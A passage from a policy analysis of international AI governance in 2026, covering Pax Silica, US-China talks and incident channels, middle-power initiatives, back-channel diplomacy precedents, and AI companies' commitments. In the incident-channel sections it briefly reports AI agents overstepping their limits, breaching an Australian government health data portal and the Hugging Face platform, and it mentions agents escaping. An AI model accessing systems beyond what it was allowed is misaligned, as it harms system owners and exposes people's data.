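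China would stay outside the partnership and remain cut off from the best chips. In Belfield's view, a rival that can't win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or resort to coercion, ranging from espionage and cyberattacks to military strikes. He thinks a joint project would alarm Beijing less than a national one, because Washington would find it very hard to secretly persuade several governments to agree to a surprise attack. Partners would also have to exchange risk assessments and details of training runs, and they could pass edited versions to China. This might ease China's fear of a sudden attack, but it wouldn't ease its fear of falling permanently behind.

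### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an existing allied group, though it has a different purpose. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and energy (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). By June 2026 it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, by Bean's count (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). That month, 35 countries signed a looser statement on AI opportunity (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

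Only ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration in November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The same ten had signed the group's founding declaration when India joined in February, according to the list in News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). None of the later members signed, perhaps because the occasion was a retreat for founders. The Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, was among those that did not sign.

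According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies, which they define as those that would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage if stolen or acquired. They also agree to protect the ports, networks and energy systems behind AI supply chains. Tseng notes that the text doesn't name China. Five proposed working groups would cover innovation-friendly regulation, adoption, supply chains, safe harbours, and security. At the retreat, governments discussed what these groups could deliver in the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

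The Pax Silica declaration sets no limit on what members may build and doesn't require them to test models. If anything, the group leans toward lighter regulation. When India joined, it and the United States promised each other "pro-innovation" regulation, which News India Times presents as an answer to "fear-based" regimes elsewhere. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the group, told Congress that the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

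Pax Silica therefore offers the kind of benefit that could hold an agreement together, but it does not require restraint in return. In principle, the United States could later make secure supplies conditional on testing models or reporting incidents. That would be easier than starting a new club, since the members and working groups are already in place. But members did not join on those terms, and some might leave.

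In practice the American group isn't a coalition of democracies, since Qatar and the UAE are founding signatories. Critics cited by Bean complain that it leaves out Canada and Mexico and that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Bean still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

The G7, an older and smaller allied group, can widen in a different way. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that forums of rich countries have been fairly open to outsiders who want to follow their AI commitments, as with the voluntary community around the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. But that invitation goes to like-minded states, which excludes China. The G7 leaders also included executives from frontier AI companies in their discussions at the June 2026 summit in Évian, France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals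 a widening US-China divide*. Six of the seven governments have no frontier developers on the scale of America's, so their access to the best models depends on decisions by Washington and a few companies. An allied group is most likely to break over this dependence, because if Washington cut an ally off in a dispute over trade or defence, the others would have good reason to look for alternatives.

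### A US-China core

The United States and China could also settle the rules first and ask other states to join later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, thinks the two countries need to lay the foundation for a global conversation, and that 2026 is a much better time to start than 2024. It argues that they can't make AI safe by themselves, because measures such as better security at biological laboratories have to be worldwide.

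*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), likewise puts the two countries in the lead and lets their governing council expand. Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, drafted with an AI model and published in the China newsletter Sinocism, is more modest. It would limit cooperation between the two governments to dangers that neither can handle alone, including those involving nuclear command, biological catastrophe and uncontrolled AI systems. Other states would adopt whatever norms had worked.

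This order has several advantages. Two parties can bargain more easily than twenty, and neither has much chance to free ride. Other states host so little computing power that for some years none of them could do much to undo the first two states' restraint.

The core states have agreed on very little so far. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails", but China's published record of their meeting adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). McGuire thinks September's summit, which produced the dialogue and the incident channel, may already have gone about as far as the relationship allows.

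An article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is one sign that the common ground may be growing. Published days before the Shenzhen meeting, it warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it for the journal's own opinion.

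States outside the core have reasons to resent it. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian commentary, criticizes the two powers for making a private arrangement while others ask for common institutions. It also questions whether their incident channel will work, because nobody has defined an AI incident. By contrast, Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like when they set up their hotline in 1963.

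A warning channel between the United States and China can miss incidents that harm other countries. In a recent case reported by VOA, Australia found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Because the developer was American and the victim was Australian, a US warning to China would not have helped Australia. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested to VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either the United States or China could trigger an alert. If the two governments adopt that trigger, they could extend it to systems in third countries with little extra effort.

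States would be harder to persuade to join later under an agreement that limits AI development. If the United States and China froze training at the level they have reached, a state that was still behind would have to accept staying behind permanently or refuse to sign. The two powers could offer it chips and models in return for signing, but they compete to sell both, and a state refused by one could turn to the other. The Tribune welcomes this competition as a source of leverage for countries such as India. It also weakens the two powers' position, since neither could credibly threaten to cut off a state that refused to join unless the other did the same.

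### Middle powers acting first

Some middle powers have already taken a joint position on frontier AI. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the joint statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including the president of the European Commission and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

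The leaders want developers to publish safety protocols, test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when an AI system crosses a defined capability threshold. The call isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds.

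An agreement whose signatories include the European Union, Canada and Australia would depend on outside countries and companies for nearly everything it asks for. The signatories' one source of leverage is their customers. If they all required the same independent tests for every model sold to their citizens, developers would have to comply or lose the revenue. This threat depends on the signatories' willingness to go without a model that fails, and a government that fears falling behind may not stay willing for long.

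Under a bolder plan, middle powers would sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence without waiting for either superpower to join. They would give up little by promising not to build it themselves, because none of them is close to doing so. For the same reason, the promise would reduce the danger very little. Similarly, countries complied perfectly with the UN climate convention because it didn't require them to cut emissions. The treaty would matter only if its members could change what the United States and China do.

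US allies have some means of slowing AI development, since the chip industry depends on Taiwan's TSMC, the Dutch company ASML and firms in Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks that allies could slow an American project by withholding these resources. But a boycott would mainly affect the United States, since export controls already keep China from buying the most advanced chips. It would therefore help China compete with the United States, which protects several of the boycott's members, including Taiwan.

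The treaty could reduce these problems by taking effect only once every important supplier had joined, and by promising Washington that the boycott would end if China accepted equal limits. Even then, each supplier would give up large sales on the chance that two governments would abandon the race. The suppliers seem unlikely to agree to that before an accident frightens them.

In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues instead propose that middle powers build frontier models together. A joint project would protect its members against a cut-off and make it safer for them to argue for strict rules. But by the blueprint's own figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had only about 7% as much computing power as the United States in October 2025. Belfield mentions a reported European Commission plan to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, but he expects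 frontier training in 2030 to require cumulative investment in the hundreds of billions.

Even a successful project would have a mixed effect on safety, because it would put another developer at the frontier. It would also be hard to reconcile with a ban. Its members could offer to stop if the superpowers stopped too, but the offer would matter to the superpowers only if the project had come close enough to the frontier to worry them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a cheaper version in which an international partnership pays existing developers for access, which would give members a better contract but very little independence.

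Any coalition of middle powers is also easy to split. At least seven countries whose leaders backed the September call also belong to Pax Silica: Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, Norway, Singapore and the UAE. Three of them signed the San Francisco Declaration eight weeks later. These countries can consistently want both safety tests and secure supplies of chips. But if Washington made them choose, it could approach each one separately, and the first to accept would weaken the rest. Middle powers may therefore gain more by bargaining together over the terms of an American-led group, while Washington still wants them in it, than by trying to bind the superpowers from outside.

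### Universal membership

In July 2026 the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Brookings, they had the first report of a new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to consider. That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel later said that the breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, The Tribune reports.

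A universal forum answers Ryan's objections better than any smaller group. The states most exposed to a pathogen or a cyberattack can help write the rules, and no government can dismiss the result as a rival bloc's project. He wants the General Assembly to start a process on verification, and a body with authority beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

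Poorer countries also have something to bargain with. Belfield points out that a biosafety failure or misuse of AI in the Global South could harm rich countries too, and that earlier treaties on biological diversity worked partly as deals in which countries offered access to genetic resources or better safety in return for a share of the benefits. An AI agreement could give poorer countries access to models in return for secure laboratories and honest incident reports.

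The leading powers disagree about whether such a forum should have any authority. In 2023, China's foreign ministry supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, according to MIRI, and in July 2025 it again called for a widely recognised safety framework. A White House adviser said the United States "totally" rejects global AI governance, according to a headline carried by New India Abroad. China gives up little by supporting such an institution while American opposition prevents its creation, so it's hard to tell how much inspection Beijing would accept from it.

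Universal membership also removes a club's strongest inducement, because no states are left outside to reward for joining, and the members have to agree on how to penalise one of their own. This matters a great deal for a limit on training, which would bind a handful of states, any one of which could wreck it. It matters much less for work that requires little from each state and improves as more take part, such as pooling scientific evidence, securing laboratories and deciding what counts as a reportable incident. The United States and China still need a definition of an incident for their own channel, and one that Australia and Kenya had helped to draft would be easier to extend to those two countries later.

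## Open talks, unofficial dialogues and secret negotiation

The United States and China could define an AI incident in open talks with other countries, but they would find it harder to discuss limits on frontier models there. A president who publicly offers to slow his country's developers can expect political attacks at home even if the rival refuses, and the rival learns how much he would give up. Governments in this position have often negotiated in secret while their official delegations met openly. The United States and China have held official talks on AI, and their experts have met unofficially. Neither government has disclosed any secret negotiations on the subject.

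### What each channel can do

Delegates to official talks can commit their governments, so they rarely depart from positions their ministries have approved. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that earlier US-China dialogues turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated crises. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military and law-enforcement dialogues.

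A track 2 dialogue brings together unofficial experts or former officials, who cannot bind their governments. According to Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, think tanks, scholars and retired officers can use such meetings to keep communication going and build expert consensus that official talks may later draw on. A track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials. The third such dialogue between China and the United States took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Chinese agencies and think tanks took part, as did the Asia Society from the American side.

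Unofficial (Track 2) dialogues on AI continued while the US and Chinese governments were hardly speaking about it. Kimmel cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. One participant describes them in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. The Chinese experts mostly wanted to discuss existing problems, such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophes and loss of control, and some proposed building a shutdown switch into frontier systems. Some Chinese experts asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the conversation on safety. An official delegate could hardly ask this so plainly, and a negotiator who has never heard the question will misjudge the other side.

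These experts may also be too hopeful. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official dialogues, and six people from track 2 and AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The track 2 and AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly everything. Thirteen people are too few for the scores to mean much, most were Kimmel's own contacts, and none were former Chinese officials. Still, one would expect the former officials to be less optimistic because, unlike the other group, they have had to agree a text with another government.

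*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues based on expert surveys and interviews, concludes that near-term cooperation is most feasible on training and skills, incident reporting and shared classifications of risk. None of these requires anyone to reveal sensitive details. The paper also calls for companies to send the people who build models to such meetings, as well as policy staff.

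A back channel is a confidential negotiation between governments, held outside their official delegations. Its negotiators can commit their leaders, which track 2 experts cannot, and they can withdraw an offer without outsiders knowing they made it.

### How a secret negotiation works

A leader has to authorise the channel and choose someone to run it. The other side must believe that this person speaks for the leader, so leaders often pick a close adviser and bypass the foreign ministry. An intermediary or ambassador then delivers a message that commits nobody, such as an inquiry about whether the other government would receive an envoy.

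Next, the negotiators test offers, usually as hypotheticals. One negotiator asks what the other's government would do if his own accepted a certain limit. If the answer disappoints him, he has made no offer, and his leader can deny that the subject came up.

Suppose, for illustration, that a deal is worth 20 to a leader, and that he loses 10 in support at home if he makes a public offer and the rival rejects it. A public offer is worth making, on average, only if the chance of acceptance is above one in three. If he makes the offer secretly, and a rejected offer leaks one time in five, the expected loss from rejection falls to 2, and the offer is worth making if the chance of acceptance is above one in eleven. Secrecy therefore leads to offers that leaders would not risk making in public. It also makes each offer less convincing, because a leader who risks so little may only want to find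 out how the rival would respond. Negotiators therefore ask for a small, observable step, such as a change in the other government's public language, as proof that the envoy can deliver.

Once the two sides have an outline, they have to tell more people. Official delegations must turn it into a text, allies may have to change their own policies, and a legislature may have to vote. Telling these groups early lets them correct mistakes, but any of them can leak the plan or organise against it. The leaders finally publish the result, often at the same hour in both capitals so that neither side can release its own version first.

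### Kissinger and Dobrynin on strategic arms

In February 1969 President Nixon told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to take sensitive business to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. Official talks on limiting strategic arms opened in Helsinki that November, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation. They soon stalled because Moscow wanted to begin with an agreement on missile defences, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well.

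Kissinger took the problem to Dobrynin in January 1971. Over the next four months they worked out a compromise in which the two governments would negotiate a treaty on missile defences together with some limits on offensive weapons. Washington and Moscow announced the compromise simultaneously on 20 May. Smith, who was supposed to be conducting the negotiation, and Secretary of State William Rogers had learned of it only the day before.

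Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive arms in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Senate approved the treaty in August by 88 votes to 2. Secret negotiation did not prevent a strong vote, but senators voted on a public text that official delegations had spent months drafting.

Leaving out the experts did cause problems. Kissinger had been vague with Dobrynin about whether the offensive limits would cover missiles on submarines. The American delegation and the Pentagon wanted them covered, so Kissinger had to reopen the point in 1972. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine missiles and the United States 710. Congress approved the agreement with an amendment, sponsored by Senator Henry Jackson, urging that any later treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet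 Union.

### The United States and Iran in Oman

By 2012, six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) had negotiated with Iran over its nuclear programme for years without a settlement. Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, offered to host direct talks between Americans and Iranians. President Obama authorised them, and Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi, obtained permission from the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Two American officials went to Muscat for a first meeting in July 2012. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger team there in March 2013.

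The Americans signalled in Muscat that a final deal might let Iran keep a limited uranium enrichment programme under strict inspection. Saying so in public would have badly hurt Obama politically, since Israel and many members of Congress wanted Iran to stop enriching altogether. The talks sped up after Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending Iran's isolation, became president in August 2013.

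Obama told the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the channel on 30 September, and US officials told the other five powers in the following weeks. Much of the draft that all six powers discussed with Iran in Geneva in early November came from the secret talks. France's foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected that the draft was too weak on a reactor under construction at Arak and on Iran's uranium stockpile. The ministers went home without a deal, then tightened the text and agreed to it on 24 November. News organisations revealed the Omani channel the same day.

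Under the interim deal, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and diluted or converted its more highly enriched stock in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors checked compliance from January 2014. The deal led to a fuller agreement in 2015, which was not a treaty. The United States left that agreement in 2018.

These two successes make secret negotiation look more effective than it probably is. Historians learn about a back channel mainly when it produces something governments want credit for. A channel that produced nothing may never become public, so nobody knows how often the method fails.

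### Confidentiality in proposals for AI talks

Kissinger returned to the subject in October 2023, when he and the political scientist Graham Allison urged Presidents Biden and Xi to discuss AI's dangers face to face and to appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. Neither this call for direct talks between leaders nor the proposals published in 2026 go as far as secret bargaining, though the 2026 proposals include discretion about particular subjects.

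*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes that the US and Chinese governments compare how they test models for extreme risks. They would not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make the risks worse. The governments would consult developers beforehand to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets or security information. Paul Triolo, the consultant who suggested a trigger for the incident channel, told VOA that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

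MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the talks should avoid negotiation altogether and remain a modest exchange of technical practices, excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Kimmel wants more openness and suggests that Washington ask the public what the talks should cover, as it did before setting up a US-China Board of Trade.

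The case for a back channel is stronger if the two countries want to limit development. Asking privately could establish how firm Trump's opposition to controls is and whether China would accept a slowdown on equal terms. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts also fear that a two-power framework would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries and its support for governance through the UN. A secret channel would let Beijing explore a deal before accepting that damage, but if the channel leaked, developing countries would have more reason for resentment than if China had negotiated openly.

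Secrecy could also prevent a rush to train, since a developer that expects a limit next year has a reason to start its largest training run now. But a government that needs technical advice will probably have to tell someone about the limit, and if only a few companies hear about it, they gain an advantage over the others.

The submarine problem could easily recur, because the terms of an AI agreement would be at least as technical. An envoy might accept a limit on training compute without realising how much developers can improve a model after training. Bringing in a few trusted engineers would reduce this risk but make the talks somewhat less secret.

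Allies could do more damage to an AI deal than France did to the talks in Geneva. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea discover that Washington has secretly traded away their companies' chip sales, they may refuse to carry out the deal.

Ratification also concerns the Chinese side. Geopolitechs reports that some in China doubt American promises will outlast an administration, since Congress or a new president could reject them. A deal that only a few officials had seen would have few defenders after an election, whereas 88 senators had voted for Nixon's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

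### Whether an agreement could itself stay secret

States can negotiate in secret, but Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat "as soon as possible", and the Secretariat publishes them. An unregistered treaty still binds its parties, but they cannot invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. This penalty would matter little to the United States and China, which would never let the court judge their AI laboratories. The rule also does not cover political understandings that create no legal duty, and the two countries have so far dealt with AI through such understandings.

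American law is another obstacle to secret agreements. The State Department must send Congress the texts of international agreements and, since 2023, some important non-binding ones. Classified agreements go to the foreign affairs committees in confidence. A president could try to avoid the requirement by putting nothing in writing, but then the two governments would have no text to consult when they disagreed.

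A secret promise made during the Cuban missile crisis did hold. On 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the promise secret. The United States had removed them by the end of April 1963. The promise concerned a single act that American forces could carry out on the president's orders, and the Soviet Union could find out whether the missiles had left.

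A secret agreement to limit frontier training would be hard to maintain because it would have to last for years and private companies would have to obey it. Spy satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Inspectors or monitoring devices could do better, but the people who run the data centres would notice them. Intelligence services might catch a large violation, but their government would struggle to complain about a breach of an agreement it had never admitted signing.

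The United States would be more likely than China to leak a secret limit on frontier AI, and would know less about whether the other side was keeping it. The US government would have to tell company executives about the limit, and they would have to tell their engineers. Investors would ask why a company had stopped a project worth billions of dollars. Without mandatory licensing, the administration would also have to persuade or pay the companies to comply. The Chinese government could more easily instruct its laboratories in private because they are more state-directed.

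Governments can more realistically publish the main terms and keep some details confidential. The Soviet Union and the United States did this with the commission they set up in 1972, which met in private to handle questions about compliance. The parties to an AI agreement could likewise publish its limits but keep secret the technical signs that inspectors look for, so that a cheat could not design around those signs.

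### Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first formal intergovernmental dialogue on AI between the United States and China. They issued separate accounts and no joint statement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides called the discussion constructive, but the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on chips.

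The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, which included specialists in AI safety. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with support from the technology and industry ministries. According to Singer, the Americans came to discuss extreme risks in technical detail, while the Chinese diplomats wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs also reports that Americans later complained privately about the lack of serious engagement with frontier risks. A few months later, the United States organised a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

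In November 2024 Biden and Xi met for the last time, at the APEC summit in Lima. The White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes this agreement to the Geneva talks. Those talks may have helped, but the delegations announced no such agreement there, and Kimmel mentions separate work on nuclear command that year. Both governments also gave up little by agreeing, since neither had said that it wanted a machine to make that decision. Still, the agreement gave them a written sentence from which later talks could start.

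Official talks on AI safety then lapsed. After Trump returned to office in 2025, the governments treated AI mainly as a dispute over chips and computing power.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Geopolitechs suggests that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, revived American interest in the subject. On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing. The summit took place on 13–15 May. Four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, but he gave no agenda for it.

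American officials supplied more detail, but only in interviews. Bessent expected talks on his proposed protocol against terrorist misuse within four to eight weeks, but the first session took about 18 weeks to arrange. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor.

In early September, two sources told Reuters that the US and Chinese governments were preparing their first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng instead discussed AI during wider trade consultations in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry then confirmed that the AI dialogue is part of the trade mechanism the two men lead and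 counted the New York exchange as the dialogue's first session, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

The US and Chinese governments published the results of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They agree on the dialogue, the incident channel and another meeting in November, but use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The word matters little in itself, but the two governments' accounts of it differed even though they were published within a day of each other.

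Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately wrote that the US-China dialogue could not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Putting AI under the trade teams has advantages because these teams meet often and have a stable working relationship, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. But according to the same analysis, the dialogue is likely to lean towards export controls, the subject that derailed the Geneva talks and that MacCarthy and Schonander want to exclude. Singer, too, rejects any exchange of chips for safety promises.

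Who is right depends on what the governments want from the talks. They can compare testing methods without making concessions to each other, and a dispute over chips would only get in the way. If they ever discuss serious restraint, China will want something in return, and access to chips is among the few things Washington could offer. The trade teams could negotiate that bargain, but they would need technical experts to judge what they were getting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that a leader's endorsement produces only a channel for talks unless there are agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

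### What the incident channel still needs

The channel needs a definition of an incident and rules on what information a warning must contain. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the required information is unclear. According to Stan, at the talks before the September summit the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That threshold could exclude a serious accident at a company, and a government issuing an alert would have to admit that it has a security problem.

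Experts who spoke to VOA suggested more concrete tests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command. The main reason to have the channel is to tell accidents from attacks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

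A direct line between Washington and Beijing will not help much if a company takes a week to tell its own government that an agent has escaped. Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to judge each case.

An emergency line also depends on the other side answering. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a telephone link set up for such emergencies. Kimmel writes that China's military did not connect the call. Routine messages about minor incidents might make this less likely, because the staff would know each other and a call would not by itself signal a crisis.

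### Shenzhen and the December summit

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. China's account presents coordination on AI safety and human control of AI as Xi's proposals and does not say that Trump accepted them.

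The best-known result of the meeting comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day. He described the understanding on military AI in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in any decision and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. These rules differ, since a ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first but probably not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or watching a screen.

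The difference matters for American plans. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, now titled Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The article adds that the White House did not answer questions about the understanding before publication.

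Trump did not describe the "joint guardrails" he announced on 20 November. He had earlier told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of trillions of dollars in value.

| Meeting | What the governments put in writing | What rests on officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts, no joint commitment | Nothing further agreed |
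| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, in the White House account | Nothing further agreed |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An intergovernmental dialogue, confirmed by China | Bessent's protocol on non-state groups |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel, in both governments' texts | The American idea of alerts for security threats |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A plan for the wider relationship, in China's account | Humans in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" |

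Even a written agreement may achieve little. In 2015 the US and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by cyber means with the intent of helping their own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether a human made a military decision or merely confirmed a machine's. Writing it down would at least settle which decisions the understanding covers.

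The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Xi said in September that he intended to go, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The G20 is unlikely to advance the talks, because the United States has asked it not to govern AI. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent and He are responsible for both trade and AI, so the AI dialogue could stop if the truce lapses.

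## AI companies as parties

Companies will have to carry out most of whatever the United States and China agree about frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies control large data centres, train frontier models and have the greatest expertise in using them. He gave these as reasons for considering the companies a danger in their own right, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. This control and expertise also give companies influence over any agreement, since a government that wants a dangerous model shut down usually has to ask its owner.

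### What a company can promise

Only states and international organisations can make treaties. If the United States signed one that limited AI training, it would still need a law or regulation to bind Google or OpenAI, and it has moved away from such rules. An executive order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Under his own voluntary scheme of June 2026, the government asks developers for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

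Investors may make it hard for an AI company to keep its promises about how it will behave. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing share offerings that could break records, although OpenAI says it won't go public this year while it works on safety. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh the public good against profit. But the directors still need investors to pay for the next data centre, and investors may refuse if a rival looks likely to release a better model first.

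A company's home government can also overrule it. In June the United States blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and President Emmanuel Macron of France used the G7 summit to explore access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). If Anthropic had already promised French evaluators access to those models, it would have had to break either the promise or the order. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the same summit that AI safety should not be left to tech companies and that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails.

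Companies can make agreements with each other, with one government or with several. Agreements among companies can be quick and technical. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that the public could already use these models, so the tests came too late to prevent a dangerous release. Companies also have no power over a rival that stays out, and antitrust law restricts what they may agree to do.

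A single government can offer contracts and legal protection, and it can threaten to regulate companies that refuse. But its authority mostly stops at its borders, and the next government may drop the agreement. An agreement with several governments suits incidents that cross borders and makes it harder for a company to play one regulator off against another. However, the foreign governments cannot protect a company from an order by its home government.

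### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk from a model it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies chose their own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalties.

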